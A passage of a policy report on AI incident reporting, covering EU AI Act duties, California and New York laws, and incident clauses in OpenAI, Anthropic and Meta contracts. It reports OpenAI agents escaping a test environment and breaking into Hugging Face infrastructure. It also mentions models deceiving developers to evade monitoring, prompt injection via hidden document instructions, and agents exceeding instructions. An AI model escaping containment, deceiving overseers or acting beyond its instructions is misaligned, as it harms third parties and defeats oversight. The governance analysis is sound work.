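An article on the legal news site Mondaq points out that the delay didn't affect general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of a model outside this class has no duty under Article 55, whatever its customers build on it.

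Article 55 sets no deadline more specific than "without undue delay." The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply, sets exact limits. Commitment 9 of its safety chapter gives a signatory 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

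The Commission has also published a reporting template for these companies. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should reassure companies worried about being sued, although a claimant's lawyers would still want to see the report.

A model provider can meet the limits only if it finds out about the incident. A signatory also commits to look for incidents in outside sources, such as press reports and public databases. It must also help downstream companies and users report incidents to it or to the AI Office by telling them about any reporting channels it has. This is the closest the EU's rules come to an incident-reporting channel between companies. They don't require the software firm to send the reports that the model company must be ready to receive.

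An incident in July 2026 showed how uncertain the duty to report still is. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts these disclosures and uses the case to argue for stronger duties to share information. OpenAI also informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

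A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a later incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv observed that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. After another incident, involving a German wiki, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code's deadlines didn't cover that kind of event.

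Part of the uncertainty comes from the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported in September that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model gets out of a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU had been affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This suggests that the formal reports had not given the AI Office a full picture.

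In these cases, the developer was running its own model and could investigate directly. After the emergency call, the model company would first need someone to tell it about the death.

### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that count:

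- access to, changes to or removal of the model's weights without permission, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The fourth kind requires no harm, so California goes further than the EU in this respect, but its law is much narrower for ordinary products. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single event of certain kinds, such as help with making a biological weapon. The misranked emergency call caused one woman's death. Nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of the model, and the model didn't deceive its developer, so the model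 company would have nothing to report in California.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally tied safety incidents to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Sidhu and colleagues note that the amended Act uses California's definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. A developer could therefore have to report the same event to New York within three days and to California within fifteen, and a model company that sells in both states will probably work to the shorter limit.

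Neither state requires deployers or integrators to report. California lets members of the public send reports to its Office of Emergency Services, so a call centre could report voluntarily. A software firm could come under these laws only by developing a frontier model itself, which few integrators could afford.

Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the AI Act in 2026 and found no way to add together related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold (cited in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). For example, if twenty cities each had a few misranked calls that harmed nobody seriously, none would owe a serious-incident report, even though the combined total would be alarming.

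No US federal statute in force in early December 2026 appears to impose a general duty on AI companies to report harmful incidents. Older federal rules still apply to particular products, including medical devices.

### Reporting through older channels

Outside the EU and the United States, governments have mostly relied on reporting systems built for other purposes. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of frontier models. They found that incident duties generally fall on companies that use or distribute AI, such as platforms and financial firms, because older laws already covered those companies. Only 22% of the provisions they collected on incident reporting and three other areas were in binding law.

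India and South Korea both use cybersecurity channels for incident reporting. Since 2022, India's national computer emergency response team has required organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. South Korean law gives online service providers 24 hours to report an intrusion. These deadlines are much shorter than those in the AI Act, but they cover attacks, so they do not apply when a model that has not been attacked wrongly ranks a call as low priority.

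Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the steps. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an incident is due within a month of that notification, and the final report on a vulnerability is due no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available. One online platform delivers the reports to all the relevant authorities, which the AI Act's reporting system doesn't yet do.

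If an attacker had tampered with the call-ranking software, the software firm might have to send a warning through this platform within a day and report the death under the AI Act within ten days. Its contract with the model company would have to let it meet the one-day deadline.

### The written agreement between a provider and its suppliers

Article 25(4), the part of the AI Act that deals most directly with contracts, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Both parties have this duty, so a small software firm can tell a large model company that it is asking only for what the law requires.

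The 2026 amendments strengthened the article by expressly adding AI models to the list of supplies and by making breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for most companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, including the EU's new class of "small mid-caps". The duty begins with the postponed rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. Companies signing contracts in 2026 that will run past those dates would do well to include the terms now.

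Suppliers that offer tools and components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption doesn't extend to general-purpose models. A company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download may therefore need a written agreement with every integrator that puts the model in a high-risk system, even though it may not know who those integrators are. The licence that comes with the download could be the only document linking the company to an integrator, and the article leaves unclear whether such standard terms are enough.

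The article also doesn't mention incidents. The software firm can argue that it needs incident information to comply, since it can hardly investigate a death or manage its system's risks without knowing that the model changed the week before. That is a good argument for a clause requiring the model company to help with investigations. It is a weaker argument for requiring the software firm to share information with the model company, because the article covers only what the provider of the high-risk system, here the software firm, needs from its suppliers.

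### Where the law leaves a gap

No provision of the AI Act expressly requires an integrator to report an incident to the company whose model it uses. Article 26(5) requires the call centre to report an incident to the software firm, and Article 73 requires the software firm to report it to the authority. Article 72 requires the software firm to collect and analyse data on how its system performs, but not to share the results with its suppliers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put no duties on integrators of this kind.

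Three parts of the AI Act come close to requiring providers to warn deployers. The first, Article 53, requires providers of general-purpose models to give integrators up-to-date documentation explaining the model's capabilities and limitations. A weakness revealed by someone else's incident could well count as a limitation. But the minimum contents in Annex XII don't include incidents, and a provider can update the documentation without alerting the people who rely on it.

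Anyone who turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by giving it a new purpose, becomes its provider in law. Article 25(2), as amended, then requires the original provider to help the new one, including by disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk system, and many general-purpose suppliers have an obvious reason to do so. Because the article concerns suppliers of systems, it may not help a firm that has bought access only to a model.

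Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system that doesn't comply with the Act to correct it and inform deployers. This would oblige the software firm to warn other call centres in some cases, but it doesn't oblige the model company to warn other software firms.

Legislators have imposed similar duties for other kinds of event. Under the EU's data protection law, a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to inform affected users about exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, which could be an AI model. US medical device rules give hospitals ten working days to report a device-related death to both the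 federal regulator and the device's manufacturer. The misranked call involves no data breach or security flaw, and the software may not count as a medical device.

Once the postponed rules apply, the software firm could therefore meet its reporting duties after the woman's death without contacting the model company. The model company might still learn of the death indirectly, because national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. But the Act doesn't require anyone to pass the news on to the model company.

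## What current AI contracts say about incidents

No law expressly requires the software firm to tell the model company about the woman's death, so any duty to do so would have to come from their contract. For most integrators, that contract is a standard agreement they accept online. The standard agreements of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest model providers, require a customer to report a hijacked account but not a death. Neither company promises to warn its customers when it finds a fault in a model.

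OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), a page on a website that tracks companies' terms, shows that it was still in place on 21 October. On that day, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* were dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Both companies also attach other documents, including a usage policy, a data processing agreement and terms for particular products.

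The table compares these terms with Meta's licence for Llama 4, a model that customers can download and run themselves.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of main terms | 1 January 2026 | 17 June 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| Must the customer report harmful model behaviour? | No; users "can report" some rule-breaking chatbots | No; "please notify us" | No; "please report" |
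| Must the provider warn customers of a known fault? | No, but it gives notice of updates that materially reduce functionality | No | No |
| What must the customer report? | Unauthorised access | A compromised account or an attack | Nothing |
| By when? | "Promptly" | "Promptly" | No deadline |
| Is there a contact or form? | A reporting feature in ChatGPT; an email address for legal notices | A user-safety email address and a feedback button | Separate channels for bugs, risky outputs and misuse |
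| What if a party breaks a duty? | Possible termination; damages usually capped at 12 months' fees | Possible termination; damages usually capped at 12 months' fees | Meta can end the licence |

### What customers must report

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement requires a customer to "promptly notify OpenAI if it becomes aware of unauthorized access" to its account or the services. A version that the US government approved in April 2026 has identical wording, so the public edition that came between them very probably does too. Anthropic's equivalent clause also covers denial-of-service and similar attacks. Under either company's terms, the software firm would have to report a break-in to its account. The misranked call wouldn't trigger these clauses, because the firm was using its own account in the normal way.

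Both companies invite reports of other problems. In its usage policy, Anthropic writes "please notify us" about outputs that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful. The policy took effect on 15 September 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. On its *Voluntary commitments* page, Anthropic also tells users that they "can report safety issues". The software firm could use either route to report the death, but it has not promised to do so.

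OpenAI invites a narrower set of reports. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, tell users they can report customised chatbots and business agents that violate its usage policies. The call-ranking software is separate from ChatGPT, and a wrong ranking doesn't necessarily violate a usage policy.

Anthropic's customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information that support compliance with the usage policy. If Anthropic had heard about the death and suspected misuse, the software firm would have to answer its questions. But Anthropic would need to know enough to ask, and the firm could object that a fault in the model has nothing to do with the firm's own compliance.

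Some products come with more specific duties. Under OpenAI's *Plugin terms*, updated in December 2025, developers who connect their apps to ChatGPT must promptly give OpenAI details of any vulnerability or breach they discover in the connection. The service terms also cover Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which can make purchases for a user. The user must monitor the accounts involved and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider, but has no matching duty to report these errors to OpenAI, which is better placed to correct the agent.

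Anthropic's terms also require each party to comply with the laws that apply to it. A software firm that failed to file a compulsory report with an authority could therefore also breach its contract with Anthropic. The requirement doesn't give Anthropic a right to see the report.

### What providers promise to tell customers

OpenAI promises to email customers if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". A customer then has five business days to decide whether to give 30 days' notice of termination. An update that made the model less cautious about vague symptoms might not qualify, because the model would still accept the same requests and return rankings in the same format, and it might have improved at most other tasks. Even if OpenAI sent a notice, five business days would give the software firm little time to test the new version on old calls. OpenAI can change beta features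 without any notice.

OpenAI also warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. The software firm might have a claim if the documentation misdescribed the model's abilities, but it would first have to discover the error. In the May 2025 edition, OpenAI expressly declines to guarantee that outputs will be accurate or that it will correct defects.

Model providers publish some information about faults. Their status pages list outages, and their system cards, the reports that accompany new models, describe test results and known weaknesses. Either might help the software firm, but a status page mainly shows whether a service is running, and a provider usually writes a system card before customers have found the model's less obvious faults. The customer also has to check these publications for news, whereas a contractual notice would go to a contact at the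 software firm, which could hold the provider to account if the notice never arrived.

Customers get stronger commitments on personal data. In its data processing addendum, in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2025) promises to notify customers of a personal data breach "without undue delay" and to give them reasonable help with their own legal duties. It defines a breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of customers' personal data, or to similar harm. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* defines a security breach in much the same way. Even if a model had dropped the word "jaw" from the caller's account, neither definition would have covered the error, because the system was working and its security had not failed.

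### What happens after a breach of contract

Under both companies' standard terms, either party can end the agreement if the other commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days of receiving notice. Both agreements generally exclude damages for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap other damages at the fees from the previous 12 months. For example, a software firm that had spent €40,000 on a model in that period could usually recover at most €40,000, even if the provider had failed to send a required notice.

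OpenAI's May 2025 agreement generally excludes liability for indirect losses if OpenAI fails to announce a change to a model, but not if it breaks its security commitments. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for beta services at $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is lower. Both companies send disputes to arbitration, so courts will have few opportunities to interpret these clauses.

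Either provider can suspend a customer's access in some circumstances. One of OpenAI's grounds is a "Security Emergency", which includes use of its services that could create a credible risk of harm to someone else. OpenAI tries to give notice first but doesn't have to. This clause could protect the public from a dangerous product, but it concerns what a customer does with a model and doesn't require OpenAI to warn other customers if the model itself is dangerous.

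The call centre has even less to rely on than the software firm, because its contract is with the software firm alone. OpenAI also states in its agreement for US government customers that no third party can gain rights from the contract. The call centre would therefore need the software firm to pass on any warning, and the contract between them would have to require that.

### Models sold through cloud platforms

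Many organisations buy access to a model from a cloud company. Anthropic's models, for example, are available through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Until April 2026, Microsoft was the only cloud company that could offer OpenAI's API, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that month that OpenAI's models would reach Bedrock within weeks.

Buying through a cloud platform can change what the model company sees. Under Anthropic's terms, Amazon and Google host and manage the service on their own platforms, and Anthropic normally has no access to customers' inputs and outputs there. If the call-ranking software used Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic might have no record of the fatal call. A report from the software firm would then be even more useful, but buying through Bedrock doesn't add a duty to send one.

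Anthropic makes an exception for "Covered Models", a class it designates itself. It can keep and review inputs and outputs from these models, even if the customer uses a cloud platform or has a separate agreement that limits data retention. The exception helps Anthropic investigate problems but doesn't oblige it to share what it finds.

A cloud customer may also have to work out which company to tell about an incident. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms and warns that changes to them may affect its services. It used to have separate commercial terms for Amazon Bedrock customers (Anthropic, 2024), and its current product terms still cover them. A software firm that buys through Amazon can therefore have a contract with each company, and neither contract has to specify which company should investigate a wrong ranking.

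Amazon, Google and Microsoft have long made their cloud customers a similar promise about data. Under the data processing terms they used in 2025, all three had to tell customers without undue delay about security incidents affecting customer data. Google's and Microsoft's general terms also required customers to report misuse of their accounts. As in OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements, these duties covered security but not harmful answers from a model that was running normally.

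### Licences for downloadable models

An integrator that downloads a model's weights usually gets even fewer promises. Many developers release weights under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both originally written for ordinary software. These licences permit use and modification and disclaim warranties. Neither requires the developer or the integrator to report incidents to the other, and neither names a contact for safety problems.

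Meta's Llama 4 licence includes an acceptable use policy that asks users to report violations, software bugs and other problems that could lead to a violation. The policy lists several channels for reporting, which is more practical help than Apache 2.0 offers, but it doesn't require users to report. Meta also can't be sure of reaching everyone who uses the model, because people can pass copies to one another, so a public announcement may be the only way to warn them all.

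### Why the terms look like this

A standard contract has to cover very different uses. One firm might use a model to rank emergency calls while another uses the same model to write product descriptions, and the provider may not know about either use. If the provider promised to warn customers about every known fault, it would have to send all of them many irrelevant messages or find out which faults mattered to which products. Both companies leave customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose. Anthropic also requires customers to tell their own users that factual statements in outputs may be false or incomplete. This general warning takes much less work to give than a specific one, but the firm ranking emergency calls would not learn from it that the model had recently changed.

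Customers have little room to add their own terms. In the government version of its agreement, OpenAI rejects any conditions that a customer includes in a purchase order. Anthropic accepts changes only in a document that both parties have signed.

The emphasis on data breaches has a legal explanation, since OpenAI's phrase "without undue delay" also appears in the breach-notice duty in EU data protection law. Cloud companies had written such clauses before they began selling language models, so AI companies had a pattern to follow for data breaches but not for harmful outputs. Sidhu and colleagues identify the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap and propose a reporting template. Without an accepted template, two companies that wanted an incident clause would have to draft most of it themselves.

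### Government contracts and private deals

Some terms that go further are public because governments disclose the contracts they use. The General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, approved OpenAI's documents for federal customers on 30 April 2026. They require OpenAI to notify a customer of a personal data breach within 72 hours. OpenAI also can't materially reduce its services to the government without prior consent, and the cap on damages doesn't apply to death or injury caused by its negligence.

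Under the same documents, customers that build on OpenAI's models in an environment approved under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, must use a moderation tool. They must also "notify OpenAI and discuss in good faith" if they detect "notable spikes on high severity abuse". The public agreement has no obvious equivalent. This reporting duty covers people's misuse of the model but not the model's own mistakes, so a week of misranked emergency calls probably wouldn't count. The duty also has no deadline or reporting form, and the documents don't define a "notable" spike or "high severity" abuse.

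Government buyers don't always get more than the public agreement offers. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, has published terms for Anthropic's government customers that contain the same account clause as the public agreement, with the same limits.

Large companies can negotiate their own terms, but outsiders rarely see them. In January 2026, the business software company ServiceNow signed a three-year agreement to build OpenAI's models into its platforms. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms. ServiceNow is an integrator with many deployers of its own, so any incident clause in that contract could affect many organisations.

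In OpenAI's government agreement, the order form overrides the other documents if they conflict. A large customer could negotiate a similar form that included advance warning of model changes or a named safety contact. Public terms show what a small software firm is likely to get, but not how many larger customers have obtained more, or whether those customers asked for incident reporting at all.

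### Two fuller models from the EU

Public bodies in the EU can use a more demanding template when they buy AI, the EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement. A group of specialists updated the clauses in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The clauses are voluntary and have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter version for others. A public body attaches them to its main contract, which covers matters such as price and payment.

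Under the corrective action clause in the high-risk version, a supplier that has reason to think its system doesn't meet the agreed requirements must correct it immediately and inform the public body. Other clauses require the system to keep logs and give the public body a way to check compliance. If the city's call centre had used this template, the software firm would have had to tell the city about a serious loss of accuracy even if it had so far caused only near misses.

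The template binds the software firm as the call centre's supplier, so the firm would still need a matching promise from the model company to learn about faults in the model. The template also puts most of the duties on the software firm, so the call centre's duty to report the death would have to come from another part of the contract, or from Article 26(5) of the AI Act once that applies.

Financial firms have a stronger position because the law prescribes some of their contract terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals with technology failures at banks, insurers and similar companies. Under Article 30, their contracts with technology suppliers must require the supplier to help with incidents related to its service, at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance. The contracts must also require the supplier to cooperate with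 the financial firm's regulators.

If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set notice periods and reporting duties for the supplier, including a duty to report any development that might materially affect its ability to provide the service at the agreed level. Article 30 leaves the length of the notice periods to the contract. The contract must also give the financial firm and its regulators the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

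After the emergency call, a similar clause would have required the model company to have its engineers assist the software firm's investigation, with the question of who paid for their time already agreed. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard terms contain a general promise of this kind.

DORA's definition of an incident fits AI less well because it concerns unplanned events that compromise the security of network and information systems and harm data or services. If an AI system stays online but wrongly refuses loans, that may not count as an incident. The duty to report threats to the agreed service level could fill part of the gap, but only if the parties include the quality of the model's answers in that level. If a contract required the model to rank, say, at least 95% of a fixed set of test calls correctly, the supplier would have to give notice of an update that might push the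 result below that figure. If the contract measured only uptime, the model could rank many calls wrongly and still meet the agreed level.

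## Defining which events must be passed on

A contract that requires companies to report incidents to one another needs to define those incidents more broadly than the AI Act defines a serious incident. The Act's definition covers events that a company must report to an authority, but the company that first sees an event often can't tell whether it meets that definition.

### Why the legal definition is too narrow

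After the misranked emergency call, the call centre doesn't know whether the ranking was a likely cause of the woman's death, which is part of the legal test for a serious incident. If the contract covered only serious incidents, the centre could reasonably wait for a medical inquiry before telling the software firm anything, while the software went on ranking calls in this city and others.

Some parts of the test depend on facts that no single customer has. For example, whether a case counts as a "widespread infringement" depends on what has happened in other countries. An employer in Lyon may notice that its recruitment software rejects an unusual number of older applicants, but it can't see that employers in Milan and Warsaw have the same problem.

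Drug companies face similar uncertainty, which is one reason partners exchange non-serious cases as well as serious ones. A patient's mild jaundice may have become liver failure by the time someone follows up with the doctor.

Outsiders also discover many AI failures before the companies responsible do. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases. The share detected internally is likely to be higher for AI failures in general, because the database collects public failures and probably omits many that companies noticed and fixed quietly. Still, a reporting trigger that relies on the first observer to understand the cause would work badly for incidents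 like these.

Governments have a similar problem when they decide which incidents to raise with other countries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds no working criteria for that decision and proposes a common set that would leave each country free to choose its response. Providers and deployers could likewise agree on which events to pass on without settling in advance how the recipient must respond.

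### What the trigger could cover

Requiring reports of harm that has already occurred is the easiest part to justify. The clause can include minor harm, as long as someone suspects the AI contributed to it. Without that condition, the call centre would have to report every patient who did badly after a call, most of whom would have done badly with any software. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) list several ways AI can contribute, including a failure to act and people's overreliance on it.

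Near misses reveal the same faults before anyone is harmed, but there are many more of them. Suppose a city's call centre takes 1,000 calls a day and its dispatchers change the software's ranking on 3% of them. That makes 30 possible near misses a day, or about 11,000 a year, and about 219,000 a year across twenty such cities. Most would be small disagreements about priority. If the clause covered only calls that a dispatcher moved to the top of the queue, and each city had one a day, the total would fall to 7,300 a year.

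The OECD's term "AI hazard" is wider than "near miss". It includes any event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, such as a badly configured tool that nobody has used yet. A contract that used the term could make every known weakness reportable.

A malfunction that causes no harm may be the earliest sign of trouble. In its draft guidance, the European Commission describes a malfunction as a system not working as intended or performing below the level stated in its technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. Any software that sorts calls will misclassify some every day, so a duty to report each misclassification would be unworkable. A drop below an agreed level of accuracy is a more practical trigger, though someone has to measure accuracy regularly.

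People can also get round a model's safeguards, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the model reads. The same method may work on every product that uses the model, so the model company needs to hear about it early. Failed attempts are too common to report one by one, so the clause could require an individual report of each new method that succeeds and a monthly total for everything else. Model companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice should find it hard to object in principle, because in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* they accept that cooperation with integrators may involve agreements to share information about systemic risks.

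For AI agents, the clause has to cover breaches of instructions as well as breaches of access rights. The call-ranking software might have technical permission to change the dispatch queue but instructions only to suggest a ranking. If it reordered the queue, a clause about "unauthorised access" would miss the event because the software had permission to make the change. Agents also take many unnecessary but harmless steps, such as opening an irrelevant file. To limit the number of reports, the clause could cover only unauthorised actions that change data, spend money, contact outsiders, reach another system or interfere with monitoring.

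Repeated small failures are easy to overlook because no single one seems worth reporting. In the illustration above, dispatchers change about 210 rankings a week. If the rate rose from 3% to 4.5% after a model update, they would change about 315. Chance alone would rarely move the weekly total by more than about 30, so the increase would stand out even if every correction looked trivial. The cause might be a new team of cautious dispatchers, but the software firm would have good reason to investigate. Reporting weekly totals also adds very few reports.

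The contract should also settle whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. A workable rule would keep a single report with a running count while the product version and apparent cause stay the same, and require a new report for a new version or the first actual harm. According to act legal, the Commission already lets providers of general-purpose models group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one.

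### Adapting the four elements of a case report

For AI, the four elements of a valid drug case report could become an affected person or system, a reporter, an event, and a suspected model and version.

The reporter is the simplest element to adapt. If an automatic monitor flags the event, the report can name the team that runs the monitor. As in drug safety reporting, a member of the public can stay anonymous.

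An affected person is harder to identify. After a week of misranked calls, nobody may know which callers waited too long. A recruitment system that favours men harms women who never learn why they received no interview. The contract could therefore allow reports to identify a defined group instead, such as "callers to this centre between 3 and 9 March". This still excludes vague rumours and gives investigators a set of records to search.

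The call centre often won't know the model or its version, so it should be able to report with only the product's name and the time of the event. The software firm should then add the rest. When the software firm runs its own modified copy of a model, the report needs to identify the original model and the changes. If several systems are suspected, the reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues allows the section on the AI system to be repeated as often as necessary.

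An event can be difficult to describe when something failed to happen. For example, a system that fails to flag a dangerous call may leave no alert or error message. The report can then describe what the user expected and what they got.

Even with these changes, some reports will lack an element. A drug company follows up on missing details before it treats a case as valid, but waiting for them would be risky for AI because logs can disappear. The recipient could instead accept any report that describes an event and gives a contact, and use the four elements as a checklist for follow-up.

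### What existing forms ask for

A report's content could draw on four designs. The OECD's design has 29 criteria. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a set of components proposed by Dixon and Frase in 2025. The European Commission has produced one template for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| | OECD | CSET | Commission: high-risk systems | Commission: general-purpose models |
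|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone | Companies with a reporting duty; also usable by volunteers and citizens | Usually the system's provider | The model's provider |
| Near misses | Yes, as "hazards" | Yes | No category for them | Only as patterns connected to a serious incident |
| Identifying the AI | Name and version, both optional | Technical data, including system and model cards | Product name, EU database number and software version | The model involved |
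| Who was affected | Groups such as children or workers, optional | Affected individuals and organisations | Estimated number of users | Victim or affected group |
| Cause | Choice from a list, compulsory | Detailed categories from the start | Likely cause first, root cause later | Chain of events first, root cause later |

The OECD's design would be most useful for comparing incidents across countries. Only seven criteria are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date and the product's version are optional, perhaps because members of the public may not know them. But a software firm would struggle to investigate a call without knowing its date. Perset and colleagues expect other organisations to adapt the framework, for example by making more criteria compulsory.

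The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) covers the product in more detail but includes little about the supply chain. Its "Model" field sits beside the catalogue, serial and batch numbers, so it seems to mean a product model. The form has no field for the general-purpose model the system uses or the company that supplied it. The software firm could mention the model company in the free-text description, but an authority couldn't easily search the forms for every incident involving the same model.

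The same template has a field for the number of users affected. The woman in the emergency-call case never used the software, so a firm that read the field literally might enter "none". Sidhu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking separately about users and non-users.

The template for general-purpose models has nine items, seven of which are needed in the first report, according to act legal. The provider can add the root-cause analysis and any related near-miss patterns later. If it lacks some of the information needed for the first report, it records that. Unlike the template for high-risk systems, this template has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

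### A short first report and a fuller follow-up

The companies that sign the Code of Practice accept that evidence leading up to a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost before anyone knows that the incident has happened. That is a good reason to send the first report before the facts are complete. The following list is an illustration of what it could contain:

- the reporter's organisation and a contact who can answer questions
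- what the system did or failed to do, without a theory about the cause
- when the event happened and when someone noticed it, to the minute if possible
- the product, and the model and version if the reporter knows them
- the people or systems affected, including people who never used the product
- the harm so far, and whether it could continue
- any action already taken, such as switching the software off
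- any authority that has received a report, and under which law

Sidhu and colleagues suggest asking reporters to mark answers as known, estimated or unknown. The call centre could then fill in most of the list in a few minutes and put "unknown" for the model version. The exact time matters because the software firm can use it to find the matching request in its logs.

The follow-up would add what the software firm and the model company can find out: the text sent to the model, its output, the system instructions, the tools available and any recent changes to them. It would also cover the number of people affected, similar events elsewhere, how to reproduce the failure, the likely causes and the correction. The OECD's framework requires supporting material at the start, but it should come in the follow-up because the call centre may need legal advice before sharing a recording of an emergency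 call, which contains sensitive health information.

### Known failures and the idea of an "expected" event

In drug safety, a serious reaction usually needs a fast report only if the product information doesn't list it. AI companies could copy this rule by treating the weaknesses listed in a model's system card as "expected". The deployer would then quickly report unexpected problems and save the rest for a periodic summary.

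The rule would depend on how precisely the card described each weakness. If a card warned only that "the model can make mistakes", every wrong ranking would be expected and the firm would never have to send a fast report. A useful entry would describe the kind of failure, when it happens and how often. For example, it might read: "When a caller describes vague symptoms, the software ranks an urgent call as low priority in up to 2% of test calls." A rate of 5% would then be unexpected, as would the same error when the symptoms were clear.

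System cards usually describe a model, not the products that other companies build with it. The software firm would therefore need its own list for emergency calls, updated for each version. It can ask the model company for help. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) agree to give integrators further information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days of a request.

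A company that can avoid urgent reports by listing more weaknesses in its system card also has an incentive to write a very long list. Regulators approve a medicine's product information, which limits this tactic, but nobody has to approve a system card.

Listed failures should not be exempt from fast reporting if they cause harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident makes no exception for known weaknesses, so the software firm would have to report the woman's death to the authority even if its documentation had predicted the error. An exemption in the contract could leave the firm without the information it needs to do so. Under the drug rules, too, most deaths are not exempt. The exemption makes more sense for harmless errors that stay within the stated rate.

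### Whether to report everything

Sidhu and colleagues explain that Dixon and Frase favour compulsory reporting of every incident and near miss, regardless of severity. Supporters of wide reporting point to harms that look insignificant individually but become severe in total. A wide rule also spares the call centre judgments it isn't equipped to make.

The Commission takes the opposite view in its draft guidance on fundamental rights, arguing that a focus on serious incidents keeps authorities from receiving information that requires nothing from them. This argument is weaker for a contract between the call centre and the software firm, because the firm can fix small faults in its own product. It is stronger for a model company with thousands of integrators, because if each sent every doubtful output, someone would have to read a vast number of reports to find the few that mattered.

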